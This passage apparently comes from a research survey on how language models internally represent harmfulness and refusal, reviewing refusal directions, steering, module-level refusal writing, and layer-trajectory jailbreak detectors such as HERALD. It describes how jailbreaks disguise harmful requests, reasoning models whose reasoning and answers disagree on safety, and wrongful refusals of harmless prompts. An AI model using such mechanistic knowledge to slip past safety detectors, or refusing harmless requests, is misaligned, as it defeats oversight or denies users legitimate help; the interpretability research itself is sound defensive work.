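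Saglam and colleagues also found that harmful and harmless requests form separate clusters at the final layer of chat models, using over 50,000 direct requests of each kind. They say that safety training promotes this separation, but they did not run the same test on base models. In another experiment, they gave chat models the same questions with and without a one-sentence instruction to reason step by step. The roughly 15 extra tokens were enough to make the two sets of activations linearly separable, and did so more consistently than differences in scientific field. Separation at a late layer can therefore show that the model represents some difference between the prompts without showing that the difference is harm.

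The strongest evidence of a confound comes from the untrained version of Olmo 3. Its weights are random, so it cannot have learned anything about harm, yet Maruyama and Pace's directions separated new BeaverTails prompts from Alpaca prompts with a high AUROC, around 0.9 in some categories. A random network still gives each word its own embedding, and traces of these embeddings survive in the later layers. If the word "steal" occurs mainly in harmful prompts, a direction fitted to the activations can pick up its trace. Maruyama and Pace agree with Wang and colleagues (2025) that a high AUROC on prompts from the same source does not reliably show that a direction represents the concept.

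A language model then paraphrased the test prompts. At early checkpoints, AUROC fell to between 0.6 and 0.8 in some categories. But for violence and privacy it stayed near its maximum even in the untrained network, so some cue other than meaning must have survived the paraphrasing.

Wang and colleagues built a better control by replacing the harmful content of prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench with harmless content while keeping each prompt's structure. On these matched pairs, the untrained network scored close to chance, and AUROC rose more steadily over training. Early checkpoints scored high again when the harmless versions were also paraphrased so that their sentence structure no longer matched, which shows that sentence structure is a confound in addition to vocabulary.

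Llorente-Saguer answers such objections mainly by testing the directions on other collections of prompts. Averaged over the 12 models, directions fitted to AdvBench and Alpaca separated HarmBench and JailbreakBench from Alpaca with AUROCs of 0.961 and 0.962. The AUROCs rose to 0.979 and 0.975 when the harmless prompts came from XSTest, where they were written to resemble harmful ones. If the directions simply detected alarming words, they should have done worse on XSTest. ShieldGemma, a safety classifier with nine billion parameters, did do worse, and its AUROC fell from about 0.99 against Alpaca to between 0.76 and 0.86.

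These results count against a simple keyword explanation, but testing on new collections does not rule out every shortcut. The harmful collections may share a style of phrasing that XSTest lacks, so a probe could classify XSTest prompts correctly by their style rather than by whether they are harmful. The matched prompts are a stricter test, and Olmo 3's rising scores on them suggest that during pretraining the model learned a distinction closer to harm itself.

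Even matched prompts have a weakness when used to locate the layer where a concept emerges. If two prompts differ only in asking for the design of a "bomb" or a "bicycle", a probe can still separate them by that word, which is readable at layer 0. Jain and colleagues point out that whether a request is harmful usually depends on the combination of a task and its object. Designing a bomb is unsafe, but designing a bicycle or describing the history of bombs is not. Yet a probe could separate even these three requests by giving "design" and "bomb" one point each and classifying a prompt as harmful if it scores two.

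A set of four requests avoids this problem: how to cause a poisoning, prevent a poisoning, cause a recovery and prevent a recovery. Causing a poisoning and preventing a recovery are harmful, and the other two are not. The harmful pair contains exactly the same words as the harmless pair, so if each request's score is the sum of its word scores, both pairs have the same total and no threshold can separate the harmful requests from the harmless ones. A linear probe on averaged layer-0 embeddings must therefore misclassify at least one of the four, and success at a later layer would show that the model had combined the words. Running such prompts through a base model and its tuned version, with the same readout at every layer, would test more directly whether tuning changes where the model computes that a request is harmful.

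## From recognising harm to writing a refusal

A base model can represent the difference between harmful and harmless requests and still continue both as ordinary text. To refuse, a model must also turn this difference into the opening words of a refusal, such as "I'm sorry". The two steps are hard to study separately because, in the usual datasets, an instruction-tuned model refuses most harmful requests and answers most harmless ones. A direction that separates the two sets could represent harm, the coming refusal, or both.

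### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They subtracted the mean activation on harmless prompts from the mean activation on harmful prompts, using the activations just before the answer. They identified one such direction for each model, the *refusal direction*, and found that changing the activations along it changes whether the model refuses. This is good evidence that the models use the direction, but it does not settle what the direction represents, because the two sets of prompts differ both in harmfulness and in whether the model refuses them.

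Suppose that harm and refusal each add their own part to an activation. Let c be the overall average, p the part that depends on harm and q the part that depends on refusal. The average activations of the four possible groups are then:

| | Refused | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | c + p + q | c + p − q |
| Harmless | c − p + q | c − p − q |

The usual datasets contain mostly harmful requests that the model refused and harmless ones that it accepted, and the difference between the averages of these two groups is 2(p + q). To tell p from q, a researcher needs prompts the model got wrong, both harmful requests it accepted and harmless ones it refused.

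### Harm at the end of the instruction, refusal at the end of the template

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected all four groups for the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B. The refused harmless requests came from XSTest and included a question about how to "sever" one's employment. Zhao and colleagues recorded activations at the last token of the instruction and the last token of the chat template. Both tokens can attend to the whole request, but refusal depends heavily on the template tokens that follow the request.

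For each mistaken case with activation h, they computed

s(h) = cos(h, average refused harmful) − cos(h, average accepted harmless)

A positive s means the activation is closer to the refused harmful requests. At the end of the instruction, s was mostly positive for harmful requests that the model accepted and negative for harmless requests that it refused, so the activations grouped by harm. At the end of the template the signs reversed, and the activations grouped by refusal. The reversed pattern began in early layers in Llama 3 and Qwen2 but only in later layers in Llama 2.

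This does not mean that each token holds only one of the two signals. If p and q are perpendicular, the activation of an accepted harmful request, measured from c, has a dot product with p + q of

(p − q)·(p + q) = ||p||² − ||q||²

The sign shows only which part is longer. If p has length 2 and q has length 1, the request falls on the harmful side, even though a probe might read the refusal signal accurately.

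Zhao and colleagues also computed a harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction and a refusal direction at the end of the template. In Llama 2, the two had a cosine similarity of about 0.1. By itself, this is weak evidence that harmfulness and refusal are separate concepts. Llorente-Saguer found an average angle of 73° between two directions that both separated harmful from harmless prompts in the same model, only because one came from pooled tokens and the other from the last token.

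Steering gives better evidence. When Zhao and colleagues added either direction to the activations of harmless requests, the models began to refuse them. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction caused the most refusals at layer 9 (94%), and the refusal direction at layer 11 (100%). In the other two models, the harmfulness direction caused far fewer refusals than the refusal direction. We would expect this if refusal normally depends on harm but also on something else.

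Both directions can cause refusals, so Zhao and colleagues needed a task where the two would have opposite effects. After each request, they asked the models whether it could cause harm, with "Certainly" or "No" as the possible answers. For a harmless request the right answer is "No", which is also a typical refusal word. Adding the harmfulness direction pushed the models towards "Certainly", as if the request were harmful, whereas adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No".

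The experiment shows that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgement of harm, but not that the refusal direction leaves that judgement unchanged. Zhao and colleagues added the refusal direction to all tokens, including the template, because adding it to the instruction tokens alone had little effect. This could push the model towards "No" just before it answers and so hide a change in its judgement.

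Two further findings support the separation. Training the models to accept harmful requests hardly changed s at the end of the instruction for those requests. Zhao and colleagues also cite work by Siu and colleagues suggesting that, at the last template token, the direction from refused harmless requests to refused harmful ones may not cause refusals effectively. Both groups were refused, so q cancels and only p should remain.

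The harmfulness direction seems to represent harmful instructions of the kinds used to compute it, rather than harmfulness in general. Zhao and colleagues averaged s over all layers and used its sign to classify texts. This method correctly classified 78.5% to 100% of the harmless requests that the three models had wrongly refused. But on a moderation dataset from OpenAI, where most texts are not clear instructions, the Qwen2 version detected only 21.5% of sexual content. Adding a small number of examples from the same category, such as 50, raised this to 94.1%.

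### Measuring what each module adds

Zhao and colleagues did not establish which layers and modules turn recognition into refusal. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) investigated this by measuring every attention and MLP update in 18 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. The models come from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and have 1 to 27 billion parameters. The prompts are 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, each paired with a harmless one of similar sentence structure.

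In the notation used earlier, layer l first adds its attention update and then its MLP update:

h′(l) = h(l−1) + a(l)

h(l) = h′(l) + m(l)

Weng and colleagues trained linear probes for harm on the updates a(l) and m(l) themselves, using 70 pairs of prompts for training and 30 for testing. They also trained probes on the residual stream before and after each update, and defined the *separability gain* as the change in AUROC:

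attention gain = AUROC[h′(l)] − AUROC[h(l−1)]

MLP gain = AUROC[h(l)] − AUROC[h′(l)]

An update can have a high AUROC and no gain. If the stream already separates the prompts perfectly, an update that repeats the same information can't improve the separation.

For refusal, they measured how strongly an activation favours words that begin a refusal. Like Marín, they applied the final normalisation and the unembedding to the activation, which gives a score z for every token in the vocabulary. The *refusal evidence score* is

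RES(h) = log Σ exp(z_r) − log Σ exp(z_c)

where r runs over eight refusal words and word forms, such as "I", "Sorry" and "cannot", and c over eight that suggest compliance, such as "Sure", "Here" and "Step". Converting scores to probabilities divides every exp(z) by the same total, which cancels here. RES is therefore the logarithm of the refusal words' combined probability divided by that of the compliance words. If the refusal words have a combined probability of 60% and the compliance words 3%, RES is log 20, or about 3.

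The *refusal writing score* (RWS) of an update is the change in RES when the model adds it:

RWS of attention = RES(h′(l)) − RES(h(l−1))

RWS of the MLP = RES(h(l)) − RES(h′(l))

Weng and colleagues calculate harm-selective writing by subtracting the average RWS on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones, because an update that raises RES equally for all prompts does not respond to harm. If an MLP raises RES by an average of 3 on harmful prompts and 1 on harmless ones, its harm-selective writing is 2.

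The RWS values, summed over all modules and layers, equal RES after the last layer minus RES at layer 0. At the last template token, h(0) is the same for every prompt, so the harm-selective writing of all modules sums to the gap in final RES between harmful and harmless prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, attention contributed −0.05 and the MLPs 12.32, which gives a gap of 12.27. A model that refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones must have a large gap, so the total adds little to what we know from its behaviour. The new information is how the total divides between modules and layers.

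### Results in 18 pairs of models

Harm was easier to read from attention updates than from MLP updates in all 36 models, when averaged over layers. The difference was largest in early layers, where attention also produced clear separability gains. The MLP gains were close to zero or slightly negative.

Part of this result follows from the architecture. At the last template token of a tuned model, any difference between prompts, and therefore the first gain, must enter through attention. The MLPs could still have made harm easier to detect with a linear probe, but in these measurements they generally didn't. Results for individual layers in individual models are less reliable, because with 30 test prompts of each kind, an AUROC of 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.04.

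Instruction tuning did not systematically raise the AUROC of either module's updates, in line with the earlier evidence that base models already represent harm. Refusal writing changed much more:

| Measurement | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Share of positive MLP writing in the final quarter of layers (median) | 23% | 64% |
| Negative writing divided by positive writing, MLP | 0.78 | 0.32 |
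| Negative writing divided by positive writing, attention | 1.66 | 1.20 |
| Specificity, MLP | 1.10 | 4.20 |
| Specificity, attention | 0.77 | 1.63 |

Specificity compares a module's positive writing on the refusal and compliance words with its positive writing on 16 random word lists of the same size. A value near 1 means the module writes about as much on these words as on random ones. Net MLP writing rose in all 18 pairs and net attention writing in 12. In every tuned model, the MLPs wrote more than attention. A ratio of 1.20 for attention means its negative writing outweighs its positive writing, so on balance attention reduces the gap between harmful and harmless prompts.

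If positive writing were spread evenly over the layers, the final quarter would hold about 25% of it. The base models are close to this. The rise to 64% in the tuned models suggests a shift to late layers, though the inputs also differed. Weng and colleagues gave the tuned models their chat templates and measured the base models at the last token of the input.

They therefore repeated the test on six pairs, giving the base and tuned models the same plain text and measuring both at its final colon. Net MLP writing still rose in all six pairs, for example from 1.1 to 6.2 in Llama-3.1-8B. The final quarter's share rose in only two pairs, from 72% to 79% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 21% to 61% in Gemma-3-12B, and fell in the other four. Instruction tuning thus consistently strengthens refusal writing, but much of the apparent move to late layers could come from the chat template. The template also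 affects the amount of writing. Llama's figure was 12.3 with the template, about twice the 6.2 with plain text.

It is also unclear what the harm probes detect in tuned models. Weng and colleagues apply them just before the answer, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations group mainly by refusal. Since the tuned models refuse most of the harmful prompts, a probe could separate harmful from harmless prompts by detecting the coming refusal. Refusal cannot explain the base models' results. It could explain why harmless XSTest requests that a tuned model refuses have higher harm scores than those it answers, even though Zhao and colleagues found that such refused requests look harmless at the end of the instruction. Even without this effect, the two findings are compatible if refused requests look somewhat more harmful than other harmless ones but still fall on the harmless side.

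### The word list and the output map

RES depends on which words count as refusal and compliance. For example, "I" can begin "I can't help with that" but also "I recommend". Weng and colleagues tested three other lists in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. One used the first token of typical refusals, which is "I" in these models. The other two used the three or eight tokens that best distinguished refusals from helpful answers. They chose these tokens from the first eight tokens of each response in a separate set.

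MLP writing was higher in the tuned model than in the base model in all 12 combinations of model and word list. It exceeded attention writing in 11. The exception was Qwen3-8B with the eight-token list, and its results deserve a closer look:

| Word list, Qwen3-8B | Attention | MLP | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −1.94 | 16.73 | 14.79 |
| First token of refusals | 0.47 | 15.39 | 15.86 |
| Three tokens from responses | −0.52 | 15.40 | 14.88 |
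| Eight tokens from responses | 7.73 | 7.16 | 14.89 |

The total hardly changes, because the model's behaviour is the same each time, but attention's share goes from below zero to just over half. In the other two models, the MLPs wrote more than attention with every list, so the general pattern holds. But a finding such as "MLPs write the refusal" depends partly on which words the researcher chose to look for.

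A deeper problem, which changing the word list does not solve, is that RES applies the unembedding to middle layers even though it fits the activations of the last layer. A middle layer may represent the coming refusal in a direction that has no effect on the scores of words like "Sorry". Suppose attention adds a vector in such a direction at layer 10, and an MLP at layer 30 responds by adding a vector that favours "Sorry". RES jumps only at layer 30, even though the refusal was settled 20 layers earlier.

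Some concentration in late layers is therefore expected for any output word, whatever the concept behind it. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the MLP with the most positive writing was in the last layer. That layer is a more plausible place for selecting an opening word than for assessing whether a request is acceptable. The scores locate where a refusal becomes visible in the vocabulary, but the refusal may have been determined well before that layer.

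### From attention to MLPs, and from middle layers to late ones

Interventions can show whether the two ends of this path are connected. Weng and colleagues ran a model on a harmless prompt but, at the token before the answer, replaced the attention updates of a few layers with those from the paired harmful prompt. This raised the final RES by T. They then repeated the replacement while resetting the MLP updates of a few other layers, mostly later ones, to their values from the unmodified run. If RES now rises by only R, the reset has blocked (T − R)/T of the effect.

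The reset blocked 64% of the effect in Llama-3.1-8B, 65% in Qwen3-8B and 82% in Gemma-4-12B, but no more than 19% in Qwen3.5-9B. The models' answers changed accordingly. Gemma refused 14 of 100 harmless prompts in normal runs, 58 after the replacement, and 16 after the reset. In Qwen3-8B the numbers were 11, 39 and 14. When the models reasoned before answering, the replacement itself had little effect on their refusals, so that case is still unclear.

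Resetting any later module might weaken the effect, so Weng and colleagues also reset attention updates in the same later layers, using prompts that had played no part in choosing the layers. Combining interventions in both directions, they found:

| Reset in the later layers | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP updates | 26.5% | 79.4% | 82.8% |
| Attention updates | −15.4% | −34.6% | 19.2% |

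A negative value means the reset made the effect larger. This is good evidence that the MLPs carry most of the effect onwards in these three models. Llama's figure is much lower than its 64% in the first experiment, which used more MLP layers.

The choice of layers is also relevant to whether refusal is located in one place. The first experiment reset MLPs in layers 14 to 18 of 32 in Llama, 21 to 23 of 36 in Qwen3-8B and 32 to 35 of 48 in Gemma, counting from 0. None of these layers is in the final quarter of the model, where the writing scores are concentrated. As a control, Weng and colleagues reset the same number of randomly chosen MLPs. In Qwen3-8B, these were in layers 32, 33 and 35, at the end of the model, and resetting them blocked only 30% of the effect, compared with 65% for layers 21 to 23.

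Middle layers can therefore matter more for refusal than the layers that write most of it. An MLP at layer 35 computes its update from a stream that already includes layer 21's output, so resetting layer 21 changes the input to layer 35 and every other later layer, while resetting layer 35 leaves earlier layers unchanged. The evidence is limited, though, because it comes from one random set in one model. The random sets for Llama and Gemma overlapped with the chosen layers and blocked 49% and 74% of the effect, not far below the 64% and 82% that the chosen layers blocked.

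When Weng and colleagues also replaced one attention update at a time, the final RES often shifted without much change in the MLP of the same layer, so the response probably builds up over several later MLPs. Together with the steering results in Llama 3, where layers 9 and 11 worked best, these experiments suggest that refusal is spread over many layers. This is consistent with Arditi and colleagues' single direction, because many modules can add to, and respond to, the same direction in the residual stream.

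### When reasoning models begin to refuse

Some models write out a chain of reasoning before their visible answer, so the token at which the refusal appears also matters. Weng and colleagues measured six Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models at the start of the response, at the start of the reasoning, at three points within it, and just before the first word of the answer. Harm stayed readable throughout, although less clearly in the middle of the reasoning. MLP refusal writing remained weak during the reasoning, then jumped to a median RES of 16.76 at the start of the answer. Because RES uses natural logarithms, this multiplies the ratio of refusal words to compliance words by about 19 million. With reasoning switched off, the median at the same point was 13.94, so the jump does not require reasoning.

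The score doesn't show that the model decides only at the end, because neither "Sorry" nor "Sure" is a likely next word in the middle of a sentence of reasoning, whatever the model will eventually do. Even if the model wrote halfway through that the request is harmful and that it should decline, the score would still be close to zero. It would be better to end the reasoning early at several points, ask for the answer immediately, and see from which point onwards the model refuses.

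Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, reached a similar conclusion without a word list. They tested GPT-oss-20B and two DeepSeek reasoning models built on Llama and Qwen. At every layer, they measured the cosine similarity between the activations of benign and harmful prompts, once at the last token before the reasoning and once at the last token before the answer. In the deeper layers, the similarity was much lower before the answer than before the reasoning.

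By the time the answer starts, however, the model has also processed its own reasoning, which may differ between a harmful and a benign request far more than the requests do. The activations may also differ because the model is about to apologise in one case and help in the other. Zhou and colleagues compared harmful prompts with each other both before and after the reasoning, which is a partial control, but they compared benign prompts with each other only before it.

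Their PCA plots also show only weak separation before the reasoning, whereas Weng and colleagues' probes could clearly detect harm at that stage. The two studies used different models, but their results could still be compatible, because a probe can detect a distinction that is not prominent in a PCA plot.

Zhou and colleagues think the gap between the stages probably arises because reinforcement learning rewards only the final answer. They also use the gap to explain why a model's reasoning and its answer sometimes disagree about safety. On the StrongReject benchmark, the two disagreed in 26.2% of responses from the DeepSeek model built on Qwen and in none from GPT-oss-20B. But GPT-oss-20B had the same gap, so the gap alone cannot be enough to cause such disagreements.

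### One direction, several directions or a curve

Finding one direction that changes refusal does not show that it is the only one. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in several languages, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) used gradients to search for further directions and found whole *cones* of directions that influence refusal. A cone contains every weighted sum of a few basic directions in which no weight is negative, so even two basic directions give infinitely many others.

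Many different directions can induce refusal through the same mechanism. Suppose a later layer starts a refusal whenever w·h passes some threshold. Adding any vector with a positive component along w then makes a refusal more likely, and a vector at 60° to w works as well as w if it is twice as long. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore argue that researchers must account for both linear and non-linear effects before they call two directions independent.

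*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared different reasons for refusing by computing a direction for each of 11 sets of refusals, including those based on safety, the model's lack of an ability, and unclear requests. The directions differed, and those related to safety were more similar to one another than to the rest. However, steering with any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing more and refusing too much. Using sparse autoencoders, the paper attributed this to a core of features shared across the categories, with additional features for each category that affect the style of the refusal.

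Zhao and colleagues' comparison of harm categories fits this account. In Qwen2, the refusal direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with the refusal directions for other kinds of harm. For the harmfulness directions, the average was only 0.6. Several representations of harm may feed into a more uniform signal to refuse on safety grounds. Whether refusal counts as one direction or several depends partly on which refusals a researcher includes.

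Hildebrandt, Maier and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models*, make the stronger claim that refusal is non-linear. They plotted the activations of harmful and harmless prompts in six small models using PCA, t-SNE and UMAP, and scored each plot by its *generalized discrimination value* (GDV). After scaling each of the D axes to a standard deviation of 0.5,

GDV = (average distance within groups − average distance between groups) / √D

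A score of 0 means the groups overlap completely, and −1 means they are very well separated. The best PCA plots scored between −0.40 and −0.51, and the best UMAP plots between −0.65 and −0.89. Hildebrandt and colleagues take the difference as evidence of non-linear structure.

But data that a straight line separates perfectly can produce the same difference. Suppose that in a two-dimensional plot all harmful prompts share one horizontal position and all harmless prompts another, while both groups have the same bell-shaped vertical spread. After scaling, the average distance is about 0.56 within groups and 1.20 between them, so GDV is only −0.45. GDV reaches −1 only when two compact clusters lie diagonally from each other, so that both axes separate them. PCA cannot produce such a plot, because its coordinates are always uncorrelated. UMAP coordinates can be correlated, and UMAP also tends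 to pull neighbouring points into compact clusters.

The best-scoring layer also changed with the type of plot. In Llama-3.2-3B, it was layer 24 of 28 with PCA, 11 with t-SNE and 15 with UMAP. In Bloom-3B, it was layer 6 of 30 with PCA, 28 with t-SNE and 25 with UMAP. Hildebrandt and colleagues conclude that Qwen2 models encode refusal early and Llama models refine it gradually, but they base this mainly on the PCA results. They also compared harmful prompts with harmless ones without sorting them by whether the model refused, so their plots may show recognition of harm rather than refusal. Training a linear and a non-linear probe to predict refusal among equally harmful prompts, then comparing them on new prompts, would test the claim more directly.

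## The path of disguised harmful requests through the layers

People sometimes use *jailbreaks*, which disguise a harmful request so that a model will answer it, for example by framing it as fiction or surrounding it with other text. When a jailbreak works, the model may have failed to represent the request as harmful, or it may have represented the harm and answered anyway. To find out which, several researchers have tracked the activations of disguised requests through all the layers instead of measuring them at one.

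A prompt's path through the layers could carry more information than its position at a single layer. Two prompts can have the same value along a harm direction at the last layer, even if one rose to it steadily and the other started there. Researchers disagree about whether such differences help detect harmful requests, and about what the paths of disguised requests look like.

### HERALD's seven features

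Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, present HERALD, a detector that classifies a prompt by its path. They record the last token's activation at each layer and use *linear discriminant analysis* (LDA) to find the direction that best separates harmful from harmless prompts:

v(l) = S(l)⁻¹ × (average of harmful prompts − average of harmless prompts)

The matrix S(l) measures how much the activations vary around their group's average, and multiplying by its inverse gives noisy directions less weight. Suppose the averages differ by 1 in each of two independent entries, and the standard deviations within the groups are 1 and 10. LDA then weights the entries 1 and 0.01, while the difference-in-means direction weights them equally.

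The prompt's position at layer l is the cosine similarity between its activation and this direction:

p(l) = h(l)·v(l) / (||h(l)|| × ||v(l)||)

This value does not depend on the activation's length, so the growth of the residual stream with depth cannot by itself produce a rise. HERALD then reduces the values p(1) to p(L) to seven features. The table works them out for two invented paths through a six-layer model:

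- Path A: 0.02, 0.05, 0.03, 0.15, 0.30, 0.41
- Path B: 0.35, 0.44, 0.38, 0.43, 0.36, 0.41

The onset threshold τ is the 90th percentile of the projections in the training data, which the example sets at 0.25.

| Feature | Formula | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final projection | p(L) | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Mean projection | sum of all p(l), divided by L | 0.16 | 0.395 |
| Total rise | p(L) − p(1) | 0.39 | 0.06 |
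| Curvature | average size of p(l+1) − 2p(l) + p(l−1), ignoring the sign | 0.065 | 0.125 |
| Monotonicity | number of steps with p(l+1) > p(l), divided by L − 1 | 4/5 = 0.8 | 3/5 = 0.6 |
| Onset layer | smallest l with p(l) > τ | 5 | 1 |
| Onset value | p at the onset layer | 0.30 | 0.35 |

A detector that uses only the last layer cannot distinguish these paths. HERALD passes the seven features to a neural network with 32 hidden units, which classifies the prompt as harmful or not.

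In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the projections of harmful prompts stayed near zero until about layer 8, then rose to 0.4 or more in the late layers, while those of harmless prompts showed no trend. The average onset was layer 7.4 for jailbreaks, 14.2 for direct harmful requests and 19.4 for social stereotypes. Monotonicity averaged 0.83 for jailbreaks, 0.58 for stereotypes and 0.49 for harmless prompts. The model has 31 steps between layers, so the projection of a typical jailbreak still falls at about five of them.

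Mohammad and Bayazıt score detectors by *F1*, which combines precision (the share of flagged prompts that are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful prompts that are flagged). They average the F1 scores for both classes. Over eight benchmarks, HERALD averaged 89.3 with OLMo2-7B, 86.3 with both the Llama and Mistral models, and 84.7 with Qwen3-8B. The best separate safety classifier, Llama-Guard-3-8B, averaged 87.8, so HERALD beat it only with OLMo2-7B.

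On WildJailbreak, a benchmark of disguised requests, HERALD scored 98.4 with OLMo2, and the best separate classifier scored 96.9. HERALD scored between 92.1 and 95.8 with the other models, so the paper's claim that it won with every model is wrong. WildJailbreak also shares source material with HERALD's training data. On 412 prompts chosen to differ from that data, HERALD with OLMo2 scored 95.7 and Llama-Guard-3-8B scored 94.8.

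### Why the paths rise

Mohammad and Bayazıt support their account with a proposition that the average path of harmful prompts rises while that of harmless prompts stays near zero. One of its assumptions is that the projection of harmful prompts increases with depth, so its argument for the rise is circular.

After a reviewer raised this, they added a version that assumes only that the *Fisher ratio* never falls from one layer to the next. This ratio is the squared gap between the groups' average projections, divided by the variance within the groups. But the ratio can grow without the path rising. If the gap shrinks from 1 to 0.8 while the standard deviation shrinks from 0.5 to 0.2, the ratio grows from 4 to 16 even though the groups have moved closer together.

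HERALD fits a new direction at every layer, so a rising path does not show that the activation moves along a fixed axis. As in the Qwen3-32B trajectory view, p(l) can change because the activation or the direction changed. Mohammad and Bayazıt fitted directions to five random selections of 80% of the training data and found cosine similarities above 0.97 between them. But they compared directions at the same layer, and any two selections share most of their examples. Comparing v(8) with v(24) would show how much the direction changes between layers 8 and 24.

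The height of the path measures how prominent harm is, not whether a probe can detect it. At a cosine of 0.4, the direction accounts for 16% (0.4²) of the activation's squared length. A version of HERALD that used only layers up to 10 still scored 80.4 in Llama, although harmful prompts had projections near zero in most of those layers.

The early onset of jailbreaks is hard to reconcile with those near-zero projections. Suppose HERALD applies one threshold to all layers, half the training prompts are harmful, and their projections are at least 0.4 in the last third of the layers. A sixth of all projections are then at least 0.4, so a threshold at the 90th percentile must also be at least 0.4, and a path near zero at layer 7 cannot have crossed it. A separate threshold for each layer would resolve the conflict. The onset would then mark where a prompt first stands out from other prompts,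 even if its harm signal is still weak.

Mohammad and Bayazıt think jailbreaks produce rising paths because their purpose becomes clear gradually. But it becomes clear over the tokens of the prompt, not over the layers. At the last token, attention in every layer can draw on the whole prompt. Jailbreaks may instead cross the threshold early because their style is unusual.

Two control tests suggest that part of HERALD's score has little to do with harm. HERALD still scored 79.9 in OLMo2 with random directions in place of the LDA directions, and it scored 82.4 when it used the first token's activation instead of the last token's. The first token's activation depends only on that token, so it contains no information about the rest of the prompt. These scores may be high partly because some benchmarks, such as HarmBench, consist of harmful requests, and a detector that flags nearly everything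 can do well on them.

Some evidence suggests that the models use the harm direction. Interfering with it in the middle layers, where the paths of jailbreaks rose most steeply, changed two models' refusal rates far more than interfering with it at layer 4 or layer 30.

### Position and motion

HERALD's results suggest that position accounts for most of its performance. In OLMo2, the final projection alone scored 87.8. Adding the mean and the total rise increased the score to 88.5, adding monotonicity and curvature increased it to 89.1, and adding the onset features increased it to 89.3. The contribution of the onset features is uncertain, because adding them raised the score by 0.2 but removing them from the full set lowered it by 0.9, even though both comparisons involve practically the same features.

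The best single layer in OLMo2 scored 88.5, only 0.8 below the full path. A second comparison in the paper gives an advantage of 1.8, but it subtracts an average over seven benchmarks from an average over eight. On the same seven benchmarks, the advantage is 1.0.

Sim and Park (2026), in *Geometry-Lite*, tested the value of motion more directly, using nine instruction-tuned models with 1.2 to 70 billion parameters and seven benchmarks. At the last token of the chat template, they calculated three margins for every layer:

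- The *centroid margin* is the distance to the average unsafe activation minus the distance to the average safe one, the same formula as the τ of Jain and colleagues.
- The *neighbour margin* is the average cosine distance to the eight nearest unsafe training prompts minus the average distance to the eight nearest safe ones.
- The *linear margin* is the score of a probe that Sim and Park fitted at that layer.

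A positive margin means the prompt lies on the safe side. Thirteen features summarise each of the three paths, which makes 39 in total. For each path, seven features describe position, such as the final margin, the lowest margin and the share of layers on the unsafe side. Two measure movement towards the unsafe side between neighbouring layers, and four describe the path's shape, such as where it first crosses the boundary. A logistic regression combines the features into a probability that the prompt is unsafe.

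Geometry-Lite reached an average AUROC of 0.955. Stacking the linear margins of all layers in another logistic regression reached 0.954, and the best single layer reached 0.941. An adaptation of the network from *Truth as a Trajectory*, which takes the displacements between layers as input, reached 0.945. The gain from using many layers was larger when false alarms had to be rare. When each detector was allowed to flag 5% of safe prompts, Geometry-Lite caught 75.0% of unsafe ones, stacking caught 74.7% and the best single layer caught 68.6%.

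Sim and Park then compared the groups of features, once on new prompts from the training benchmarks and once on benchmarks left out of training:

| Features | AUROC, same benchmarks | AUROC, new benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Position (21) | 0.954 | 0.898 |
| Movement (6) | 0.900 | 0.795 |
| Shape (12) | 0.851 | 0.776 |
| Position and movement (27) | 0.955 | 0.898 |
| All (39) | 0.955 | 0.898 |

Movement alone separates the prompts fairly well, but combining it with position works barely better than using position alone. This makes sense if the two measures largely overlap, since a path that starts near the boundary and ends far on the unsafe side must have moved in that direction.

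The conflict with HERALD is smaller than the papers' conclusions suggest. Mohammad and Bayazıt treat the total rise as part of a path's shape, but Sim and Park count the change from the first layer to the last as position. Monotonicity and curvature are the only HERALD features that depend on individual steps between layers, and they added just 0.6 to 0.9 points of F1 in the three models tested. These two features may have had more to add in HERALD because it starts from a few summaries of one projection, while Geometry-Lite already has 21 position features from three margins.

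The steps between layers add no information to the full list of positions, as with the displacements in *Truth as a Trajectory*. Monotonicity may still be a useful summary, because a linear classifier given every p(l) cannot count how many steps go up. A small recurrent network given HERALD's raw projections in order scored 88.9 on OLMo2, close to the 89.3 obtained with the seven features.

Movement across layers could still matter for disguised requests in particular. HERALD's features improved on the final projection by 2.1 points on WildJailbreak, compared with 1.5 on average. When Sim and Park left WildJailbreak out of training, the best single layer scored an AUROC of 0.835, stacking 0.965, the displacement network 0.984 and Geometry-Lite 0.990. The last gain may come from the neighbour margin rather than the path features. Sim and Park averaged their comparison of position and movement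 over benchmarks, so it could hide an effect limited to jailbreaks. Researchers could settle the question by adding monotonicity and curvature to a complete list of layer positions and testing the result on disguised prompts alone.

The choice of readout made a clearer difference than motion did. The centroid margins alone scored only 0.883 on the training benchmarks, but on the three hardest held-out benchmarks they scored 0.837, compared with 0.821 for all 39 features. The gap between safe and unsafe prompts, measured in standard deviations, fell to 31% of its training value for the linear probes but only to 95% for the centroid margin.

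HERALD's LDA directions are also optimised to separate the training prompts, so its paths may look different on new data. In Llama, HERALD's F1 score on HarmBench fell from 97.6 to 84.9 when Mohammad and Bayazıt trained it on a different collection of prompts.

### A signal that peaks and then falls

Hoffend (2025), a student researcher writing on the forum LessWrong, reports a different path for disguised requests in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The experiment used 300 sets of three prompts, including 60 sets for jailbreaks. Each set has a base prompt, a harmful variant and a paraphrase of the base prompt. At each of the 80 layers, Hoffend calculated

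s(l) = d(base, variant) − d(base, paraphrase)

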